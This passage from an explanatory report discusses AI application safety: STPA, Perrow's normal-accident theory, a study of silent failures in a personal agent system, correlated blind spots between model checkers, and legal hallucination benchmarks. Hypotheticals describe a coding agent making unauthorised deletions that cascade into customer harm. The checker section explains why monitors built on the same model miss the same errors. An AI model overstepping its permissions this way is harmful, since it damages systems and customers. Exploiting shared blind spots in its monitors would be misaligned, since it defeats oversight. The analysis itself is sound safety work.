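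STPA takes a lot of work. In the 2023 study, the lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours applying each method to each stage, on top of the interviews and workshops, and produced only a partial analysis. The lead analyst of the 2024 study met the insulin doser's developers monthly for eight months. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes the effort required as the main limit on the method's wider use.

Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA is much cheaper than traditional methods. The 2023 study does not confirm this, since it gives the same range of hours for STPA and FMEA. Their better argument is that an analyst can begin STPA before anyone has written detailed designs, when a missing requirement is easy to add. Before signing a contract, the hospital could have found the problem with the medication list by asking a few clinicians how they updated it. STPA also seems to take modest effort compared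 with testing. If an expert needs five minutes to check each of 3,000 drafts, the checking takes 250 hours. This checking would let the hospital estimate the tool's accuracy, but it would not uncover the second scenario.

A related objection is that the results depend on the analyst. Someone who draws the system's boundary around the recorder, the model and the draft will miss the separate medication list. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this in both studies, and in the later one they add that analysts who are free to include social factors are also free to leave them out. The later study recommends that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare their lists. It also argues that listing the losses first makes omissions visible, so that a patients' representative, for example, could object that privacy is missing. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas,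 2025) offers a formal structure for loss scenarios, intended to guide beginners who get stuck and help reviewers find gaps. These measures should make analyses more consistent, though a reviewer working from the same diagram can miss the same hazards as the analyst. A stronger check would be to have two teams analyse the same product separately and count the hazards that both find.

The third objection is that STPA produces no probabilities. The hospital might finish with fifty constraints and enough money to enforce ten, and STPA doesn't rank them. FMEA at least gives each failure a score. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, and regards failure probabilities as a poor guide to modern systems. In one of the handbook's examples, the manufacturer had calculated that aircraft battery cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries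 malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

One badly wrong estimate does not show that nobody should make estimates. Leveson and Thomas also argue that software and people do not behave randomly in the way such calculations require. Zhao defends probabilities on the basis of the assessor's uncertainty about inputs, which seems right for a single component doing a stable job. For example, a hospital can measure how often drafts contain a serious error.

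Combining such measurements can mislead the hospital, because the share of errors clinicians catch may depend on how often the model makes them. Suppose 1 draft in 100 has a serious error and clinicians catch 90% of these errors, so 1 signed note in 1,000 is wrong. The supplier then improves the model until only 1 draft in 400 has a serious error. If clinicians still caught 90%, 1 note in 4,000 would be wrong. But clinicians who rarely see errors may check less carefully. If they now catch only half, 1 note in 800 is wrong, and the system is slightly less safe than before even though the model makes a quarter as many errors.

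These numbers are invented, and a hospital would have to measure its own. STPA helps it decide what to measure. For example, after working through the second scenario, the hospital would know to count the signed notes whose doses differ from those on the medication list.

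## The view that complex systems will have accidents

Leveson's method relies on analysts finding dangerous interactions before they cause harm. The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that anyone can find them all. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems have so many hidden interactions, and leave people so little time to respond, that serious accidents will happen eventually, however carefully people run the systems. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the nature of the system, not that they are frequent.

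### Interactions and coupling

Perrow sorted systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In linear interactions, parts affect each other in a familiar sequence, or where operators can see it happen. If one machine on an assembly line stops, unfinished goods pile up behind it and everyone can see why. In complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot see or cannot quickly understand. A part that serves several functions often causes such interactions, because its failure shows up in several places at once.

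A loosely coupled system has slack, so people can pause the work, change the order of the steps or find a substitute. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, usually in a fixed order, and a failure can spread before anyone intervenes.

In a component-failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence the designers could anticipate, as when a dam cracks and floods the valley. In a system accident, which Perrow also called a normal accident, several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light led operators to believe it had closed. Other readings suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021),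 in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, note that two pressure gauges also gave conflicting readings, which further confused the operators.

Perrow's prediction applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. A university is complex, but it has enough slack that surprises rarely become disasters. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand most of the ways it can fail.

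The grid suits applications better than models, because builders can put the same general model into products in any part of it.

| Application | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| A drafting aid whose letters an employee reviews | Linear: request, draft, review, sending | Loose: the employee can wait, rewrite the letter or discard it |
| A support assistant that can issue refunds | Mostly linear: it reads the policy, checks the account and pays | Fairly tight: the money leaves at once, and a mistake can recur with many customers before anyone notices |
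| A coding agent with write access to live systems | Complex: one change can affect databases and programs that the agent never examined | Tight: changes take effect in seconds, and some deletions are permanent |

The drafting aid and the refund assistant can still fail badly. If an old policy file leads the assistant to pay refunds that nobody is owed, the phone company loses money through a sequence of events it could have anticipated. Of the three systems, the coding agent is the one to which Perrow's theory applies. Suppose it deletes a database table that no code in its project uses. Another team's monthly billing program looks for the table, finds no data and records that no customer owes anything. A third program then cancels every customer's direct debit. Both older programs work as intended, and the agent's own tests pass.

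Perrow concluded from the grid that builders should simplify a system or loosen its coupling, and should abandon it if they can do neither and an accident would be catastrophic. He wanted to abandon nuclear power for this reason. The phone company has easier options, such as holding large refunds until the next morning or letting the agent change only a copy of the live system until an engineer approves the result. Both would sacrifice some of the speed for which the company bought the software.

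### The case for applying the theory to AI

*Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (Maas, 2018) was among the first papers to apply the theory to AI. It argues that AI systems are prone to such accidents and that regulators should plan for them. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) goes further. It argues that AI systems are already highly complex and that coupling will tighten as more algorithms interact directly, and concludes that a normal accident will eventually happen.

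Williams and Yampolskiy argue that giving AI components broader roles makes a system harder for its operators to understand. They give an example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers began using controllers that adjust their own model of the machine they control. While the machine runs steadily, its readings vary too little to keep the model accurate, so the model slowly drifts until the machine starts to oscillate. The oscillation produces more varied readings, the model corrects itself and the machine settles down. Designers could not foresee this "bursting" because it happened only when the controller ran a real plant. An operator would see a stable machine misbehave for no apparent reason and then recover.

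Tools that explain an AI system's behaviour could help operators, but Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a wrong explanation can be worse than a bare report of a malfunction, much like the conflicting gauges at Three Mile Island.

These arguments are stronger for some applications than for others. Nobody fully understands the model inside the drafting aid, but the employee only has to judge the letter. An opaque part creates complex interactions when builders connect it to many other parts, and how tightly the system is coupled depends on how much the part can do through those connections before a person can intervene. Bianchi and colleagues are therefore partly predicting what builders will choose to connect.

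### Silent failures in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records in unusual detail how small parts of an AI application interact. Wu owns and operates a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as nightly summaries of research notes, and sends the results through messaging apps. It can call models from eight providers. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while its automated indicators showed nothing wrong. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks.

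Wu sorted the incidents into five classes by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the operating system or other surrounding software | 1 | A messaging app folded long messages at an undocumented length |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors that a program hides or strips of their cause | 5 | An alert read "Bad Gateway" when the real problem was a used-up quota |
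| Fabrication from contaminated input | 4 | A model turned error messages into industry news |
| Forgotten steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

The invented news began with a malformed character in text the system had collected. The character made a request to a model fail, and a logging routine wrote the error message where the next program expected research findings. A model meant to identify themes in the findings then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user.

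In another incident, the agent saved notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a file that the surrounding software reserved for its own use. Whenever the file contained text, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Another component removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages. Every reply to the user was blank for 13 hours, although each component worked as designed. This is the kind of complex interaction that Perrow described.

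The longest failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk were failing because the operating system denied scheduled programs access to the disk. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Wu rejected six other explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log. Across the incidents, Wu found that how long a failure stayed hidden depended on where it occurred, not on how complicated the code was. The failures that stayed hidden longest were between components, such as between a program and the operating system, or between the list of jobs and the schedule that ran them.

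Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, but this was almost guaranteed because Wu studied only failures that had escaped the checks. The more telling result is that 12 of the 15 had a kind of cause that nobody had thought to check for. Checks added later would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15, so people did learn from the incidents. But safeguards also caused failures. A program that Wu built to keep the schedule in line with the list of jobs caused three incidents.

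Wu now tries to remove a mechanism before adding one, as Perrow might have advised. The paper reports fewer incidents since then, but silent failures appeared at a roughly constant rate throughout the study, so the benefit is uncertain.

The record supports Perrow's claim about complexity but hardly tests his claim about coupling. The assistant mostly sent messages to one person, who could reread or ignore them. On Perrow's grid it belongs with universities, which are complex but loosely coupled, and none of the incidents was a disaster. Whether similar interactions would cause disasters in a tightly coupled system is an open question.

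The study also covers only one system, on one computer, over eight weeks. Wu classified the incidents with an AI assistant that had helped build the system and also drafted the paper, and no independent coder checked the classifications. A person found about 70% of the failures by reading the output, but a less attentive owner might have noticed fewer. The study omits failures that were still hidden when it ended, so the longest time a failure went unnoticed may have been more than 60 days.

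### Products and checkers that share a model

Parts of a system can also fail together because they share a cause, without one failure triggering another. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Kroll and colleagues mention a faulty update to one popular security program, which stopped a large share of the world's computers and disrupted transport and financial markets.

General models create the same kind of dependence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that products built on the same model may fail together. If a supplier's update makes a model worse at reading dates, a phone company, an airline and a bank could all start giving wrong refund deadlines at the same time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar. This differs from Perrow's tight coupling, because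 identical products can fail together even when each has plenty of slack.

A shared cause can also leave people without an alternative. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some agreement is reasonable, because the firms were filling the same job and some applicants did not suit it. But an applicant whom one model wrongly marks down is less likely to do better elsewhere.

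Common causes matter especially when one model checks another's work. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of errors. If the misses have a correlation of *ρ* and each checker's miss rate is *m*, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + *ρ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both checkers miss an error is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 10,000 errors, 550 get past both checkers, compared with 100 if their misses were independent. Once the first checker has missed an error, the second misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%. With a correlation of 1, the second checker catches none of the errors the first missed, and 1,000 get through.

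The formula follows from the standard definition of correlation, which *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies to models that validate each other's work. The paper recommends assuming a high correlation, even 1, between checkers from the same model family unless there is stronger evidence. Builders may not know that their checkers share a model family. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) points out that under verification standards, organisations count as independent if they are separate, but two unconnected companies can license the same model. He proposes measuring independence instead. If a reviewing model misses 30% of the flaws in another model's code but only 10% of flaws that testers planted independently, the ratio of 3 shows that the two models share blind spots.

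Models are particularly poor at checking their own work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites Tsui's study of 14 open-weight models, which on average missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when these came from an outside source. A builder might therefore gain something just by presenting an answer to the checker as somebody else's work.

### How often different models make the same mistake

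Using a different model as the checker should help, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent. Kim and colleagues compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on harder questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

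Some of this agreement may come from flawed questions. Accurate models mostly fail on questions that are misleading or wrongly marked, so they tend to fail on the same ones. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models and found that flawed questions explained some cases where nearly all the models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, so a builder who could identify the best model would do better to use it alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, from which the researchers conclude that the models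 collectively "know" the answers. But each question had four options, and 15 random guesses would include the right one about 98.7% of the time.

Engineers found that separately written programs can share mistakes long before language models existed. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each result. Their 27 programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents from several companies in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). The researchers ran a million inputs through 48 programs that had passed an initial screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Many of these programs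 had made the same geometry mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of individual failures, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. At the 95th percentile, where shared mistakes dominate, failures fell only from 429 to 419.

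*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all five, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made little difference.

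Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed less like the others, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models erred more alike. The two groups used different tasks and measures. Kim and colleagues counted matching wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same tests more often than chance would predict. Neither result shows how two models would behave in, say, a billing assistant, so a builder would have to measure that. Adding a different kind of check may be a better use of the builder's time. Ghanem notes that conventional analysis software can restore independence for the faults it covers. For example, an ordinary software filter that checks deadlines against the current policy would not be prone to the model's errors.

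### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control called them high-reliability organisations and looked for what they have in common. Williams and Yampolskiy write that these organisations put safety first, build in redundancy, train continuously and let staff close to the work make decisions. Kroll and colleagues add that they value maintenance and investigate small irregularities instead of getting used to them.

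Perrow thought no organisation could manage a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan. High-reliability theorists reply that an organisation can do both if it sets goals centrally and trains its staff well enough to trust their decisions. They would therefore try to prevent accidents through practice and supervision. For example, a company with a coding agent would rehearse restoring its live systems, investigate every near miss and let any engineer stop the agent without asking permission.

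Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory because there had never been an accidental nuclear war, but Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer stopped them on the runway.

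Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. The alarm was a safety device, so the case also shows how redundancy can add interactions that nobody foresaw. A builder who accepts Sagan's argument would analyse each new safeguard as a possible cause of accidents, and would not treat a lack of past accidents as strong evidence of safety. But a high-reliability theorist could answer that the officer did stop the planes.

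Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the theories by considering how safety changes over time. Good practices prevent accidents while people follow them. After a long safe period, staff start to take shortcuts, which do no harm until an emergency requires everyone to work closely together again. On this account, the company should watch for signs of drift, such as engineers approving the agent's changes in batches. Shrivastava and colleagues also point out that it hardly matters whether an accident is inevitable if the system will probably be retired before it happens. This is a serious problem for Perrow, because his prediction gives no date or rate and is therefore almost impossible to refute.

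### Warnings that nobody acted on

Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, argued in 1999 that Perrow's theory explains very few accidents. Perrow had accepted that most accidents are component-failure accidents, and did not count even disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl as system accidents. Hopkins also complained that the theory's definitions of complexity and coupling are too loose to apply consistently. The placements of the three AI applications have the same weakness because they rest on judgement. Another analyst might call the refund assistant loosely coupled, for example, because the company can ask for its money back.

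Hopkins later argued that poor management explains even Three Mile Island. A similar valve had stuck open at another plant 18 months earlier, and the lesson never reached Three Mile Island's operators. If he is right, companies will prevent more accidents by learning from ordinary failures than by worrying about unforeseeable ones. Many failures in AI applications, such as an answer based on an outdated refund policy, are ordinary in this sense.

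Kroll and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. They say people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters and did not act on them, and they call it a misconception that unforeseeable interactions were to blame. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned that launching in the cold raised the risk of failure, but managers under pressure launched anyway. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

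They partly agree with Perrow, and cite him for the point that parts can work correctly and still combine to cause a disaster. Their view and his are compatible if people knew about a hazard in general but didn't foresee the exact sequence of events. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators search for ignored warnings after a disaster, but rarely count the warnings about disasters that never happened. A company can't stop work every time an engineer is worried, so it needs a way to decide which concerns justify stopping.

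Kroll and colleagues recommend deciding this in advance. They think permission to dissent is not enough unless dissenters also have protection and real influence over the decision. They point to site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree beforehand how much failure they will tolerate, and they postpone new features once a service exceeds that limit. A company with a coding agent could similarly agree to suspend the agent's write access after a second unauthorised deletion, until engineers have explained both. Nobody would have to predict how the deletions might happen. Managers could still override the rule, as they can in site reliability engineering, where overrides are deliberately difficult and require a written review afterwards.

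## Whether better models make applications dependable

Suppose the phone company replaces the model in its support assistant with a newer one and changes nothing else. If the model is the main source of failure, each newer model should give fewer wrong answers. Engineers who define reliability by use would expect the effect to depend on what customers ask. A better model would not prevent the accidents that Leveson describes, in which every part works as designed. According to Perrow's theory, a new part can also introduce new interactions.

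Law is a good field for comparing these predictions because anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists and what it says. In the tests published between 2024 and 2026, some legal errors became much rarer with newer models. But the improvement has not been steady, and the same new model has made one application better and another worse.

### Legal research tools in 2024

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, sell databases of cases and statutes to lawyers. When they added language models to these products, they advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

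Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims. They wrote and preregistered more than 200 legal questions, committing to them before seeing any results. They then put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI and, for comparison, GPT-4. They reviewed the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

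Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's tool each hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Westlaw's tool hallucinated most often of the three and answered 42% of questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of questions, either refusing to answer or failing to cite proper support.

Some errors involved real cases. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. An assistant that quotes last year's refund policy makes a similar error. A better model would help only if its training data included the 2022 decision or the search retrieved it.

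The vendors disputed the results. The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a collection of guides and templates, instead of Westlaw's tool. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reports that critics attacked this omission and that the researchers explained that Thomson Reuters had denied their repeated requests for access. The revised version included the tool, which did worse than the others. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024) reports that the company put the tool's accuracy at about 90%. LexisNexis told Lerner, a reporter for Law360 Pulse, that it had had no contact with the researchers before the study and that its internal research showed a lower hallucination rate.

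Both sides could be right about the questions they tested. Magesh and colleagues designed their questions to reveal weaknesses, so a vendor that tested everyday requests could well find fewer errors in the same product. The range of 17% to 33% is therefore a poor estimate of what a typical lawyer experienced in 2024. It is still good evidence against the claim that retrieval had removed hallucination, since a few dozen counterexamples are more than enough to refute that claim. LexisNexis's promise could also be read more narrowly, to mean that every link leads to a real document, whether or not the document supports the sentence beside it.

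### Surveys of state law

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested later tools from the same vendors on a different task, finding how the law varies across the fifty US states. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, with the correct answers taken from tables compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions that existed, but only half of those it reported were real. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions that existed, and 69% of those it reported were real.

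Comparing these scores with the 42% and 65% from 2024 does not show whether Westlaw or LexisNexis improved, because the questions, the scoring and the parts of the products tested were all different.

The more useful comparison is with STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, which scored 83%. STARA attaches the definitions and cross-references that a provision depends on before a language model judges whether the provision is relevant. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from each question. These differences suggest that the software around the model matters a great deal, although the products may also run on different models.

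The answer key also had errors. STARA found five states with self-employment programmes, or laws allowing them, that the government's lawyers had missed. Correcting such omissions raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers corrected only STARA's score, so the commercial tools' true scores may also differ from the published ones.

### Eight retrieval systems in 2026

Separating the model's effect from that of the rest of the application requires changing one part at a time. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight research systems, pairing each of two search methods with each of four models. One search method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The other, E5, compares vectors representing the question and each passage. The models were GPT-4, GPT-5 and two with openly published weights, Llama 3.1 8B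 and Mixtral 8x7B.

The benchmark has 317 questions with expert-validated answers. Of these, 149 are in English and concern the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 are in French and concern a national civil code. Most ask for an explanation of legal rules, while 33 ask for a particular fact, 13 contain a false assumption and 3 depend on a place or date. As a check, a legal expert wrote 142 further questions, half on each law.

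Das and colleagues split each answer into its smallest factual claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support it. The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim. There are no results for Mixtral on the expert's questions.

| Search and model | GDPR | Civil code | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
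| BM25, Llama | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| BM25, Mixtral | 20.1% | 41.1% | – | – |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| E5, Llama | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |
| E5, Mixtral | 21.5% | 13.7% | – | – |
| E5, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |

On the benchmark's questions, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 cut the hallucination rate by more than a third with BM25 search. With E5 search, it raised the rate by 80% on the GDPR and more than doubled it on the civil code. GPT-5 also had the higher rate in all four comparisons on the expert's questions, so overall it did better than GPT-4 in two of the eight comparisons.

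One reason is that GPT-5 wrote longer answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong. With BM25, its answers on the GDPR contained about 18 claims on average, compared with 13.5 for GPT-4. But length is only part of the explanation, because with E5 the share of individual claims on the GDPR that were hallucinated also rose, from 3.0% to 5.6%.

GPT-5 looks much better under a stricter definition that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. It beats GPT-4 in six comparisons, ties in one and loses in one. GPT-5 seems to make more unsupported claims than GPT-4 but fewer plainly wrong ones. Unsupported claims can be true, so a lawyer who checks every claim might prefer GPT-5, though perhaps not if they are paying for the time the checking takes.

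The strict figures need some caution because they are higher than the ordinary ones in 10 of the 28 results. This should be impossible, since every contradicted claim also counts as hallucinated under the ordinary definition. For example, E5 with GPT-4 has an ordinary rate of 4.2% and a strict rate of 18.3% on the expert's GDPR questions. The two measures presumably come from different ways of labelling claims, and the lowest rates in the table may be too low. Das and colleagues leave expert review of the labels to future work.

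Das and colleagues did not trace each error to the search or to the model. The pairings show only that neither part had a fixed effect. With Llama, for instance, switching from BM25 to E5 raised the rate on the GDPR and lowered it on the civil code. They conclude that better retrieval alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Their results support the same conclusion about better models, since the benefit of GPT-5 depended on the search method, which the builder chooses.

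The benefit of a better model also depended on who was asking. With BM25 search and Llama, 80% of answers to the kind of civil-code questions that citizens ask contained a hallucination, compared with 26% of answers to legal experts' questions. With the same search and GPT-5, the rates were 3% and 12%. A builder who tested both models only on experts' questions would have missed the larger improvement on citizens' questions. However, there were only 35 citizens' questions, so the 3% is a single bad answer.

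Questions with false assumptions remain difficult. One example asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the GDPR has no such requirement. All six systems tested on the expert's GDPR questions hallucinated most often on questions of this kind. Retrieval helps little here because a law rarely lists the duties it does not impose.

### Newer models that cite more

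*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave the same 92 prompts for legal documents to eight generations of the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, released between late 2023 and late 2025. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the reference belonged to a different case.

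GPT-3.5 models invented or mismatched about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, an increase that the researchers calculated was very unlikely to be due to chance. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have an 88% chance of having no such errors at GPT-4o's rate, and a 51% chance at GPT-5.1's.

The comparison is limited to the models that people got for free, which a supplier may choose partly for their cost. The prompts imitated documents that had already got people into trouble in court, so the rates may not match those for ordinary legal work. The definition leaves out real cases that do not support the argument, so all the figures are lower bounds.

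Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones than GPT-3.5, which mostly cited landmark decisions. Citing obscure cases may improve the argument, but it gives the model more chances to be wrong and the reader more work.

The same pattern appears in a test without a legal database. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had three models answer 21 exam questions under three kinds of prompt, producing 189 essays. Law faculty marked the essays, and a law graduate checked every reference to a law or precedent. Of the 441 references to precedents, 66.9% were false, as were 14.8% of the 2,575 references to laws.

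OpenAI's o3, the newest of the three models, accounted for most of the false references. Given only the exam question, it averaged 29.8 points out of 100, while the older GPT-4o averaged 16.2. But 34.7% of o3's references were false, compared with 11.7% of GPT-4o's. Because o3 also cited far more references overall, its answers contained 236 false ones, while GPT-4o's contained 12.

Better source material improved results more than a newer model did. When the prompt included sample answers and the relevant laws, Claude 3 Opus, the oldest of the three models, averaged 37.1 points, with 5.1% of its references false. With the same material, o3 averaged 30.5 points, with 22.8% false. These differences are not small, though smaller ones would mean little because one person checked all the references and one expert marked each subject.

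Both studies show that a newer or more capable model can be less reliable at a particular task. Neither shows that newer models are worse in general, and neither covers a model released in 2026. Outside law, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' consistency stayed low across models released up to mid-2026.

### Updates and the tools around the model

A supplier's update can make a product worse even if the builder changes nothing. If a drafting tool had passed its tests with the mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and later switched to GPT-5.1, its rate of false citations could have risen fivefold. A builder who checked only the quality of the writing might have thought the tool had improved.

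The builder can reduce the risk with software that checks citations, and newer models are useful for this. Liu and colleagues planted errors in old court briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors but also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 55.0%. If both figures were calculated from the same totals, about six in ten of its alarms were false.

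Wrong page references were among the hardest errors to catch, and GPT-5 found only about half of them. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the work, attributes this weakness to missing information, since free databases often leave out the official page numbers. Improving the model would not supply them, but access to a better database would help both the model and people who check citations by hand.

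### Court decisions about hallucinated material

Court decisions record some of these failures. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, most often invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 at the end of December 2025. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, 2,184 on 10 October.

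The database has tripled in size in under ten months, but its growth has been steady. It gained 743 cases in the 139 days to 17 May and 729 in the next 146 days, or about five a day in both periods. In 2025, courts wrote an average of fewer than two of the listed decisions a day. So it is fair to say that cases have plateaued in terms of new entries per day.

That plateau may not last or apply to everyone. Entries can appear some time after the decision, and the collection depends partly on volunteers, so the pace of new entries may reflect how fast people can report cases. The number is still rising among US lawyers. Vaquill counted 207 entries involving them for all of 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October.

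These numbers cannot give a failure rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. If the number of such filings quadrupled while the share with invented citations halved, bad filings would double even though the tools had become more reliable. A plateau could mean that models had improved, that lawyers had become more careful or that judges had stopped writing about the problem. The database also misses false citations that nobody noticed.

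Liu and colleagues note that 633,000 civil cases were pending in US federal courts in 2025. The database has far fewer American entries, at 1,492, but dividing one figure by the other would not give a meaningful rate, because the entries span several years and include state court cases.

Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. People who represent themselves often have no subscription to a legal research service, so they are less likely to catch a false citation. They also mostly use general chatbots rather than specialised products, which makes the database weak evidence about specialised applications.

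The data on which tools were used are even weaker. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified", and 117 name at least one tool. Of those 117, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the data suggests specialised legal tools are more reliable. That may be true, and the 2024 test also suggests it, but the database cannot show it, since ChatGPT could appear more often simply because more people use it. The entries do show that legal products can also produce errors. In April 2026, for instance, a US appeals court warned that risks remain even with tools from trusted legal providers, in a case where a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?*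 (2026) describes a federal case from October in which the person who wrote several filings had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### The same product across model generations

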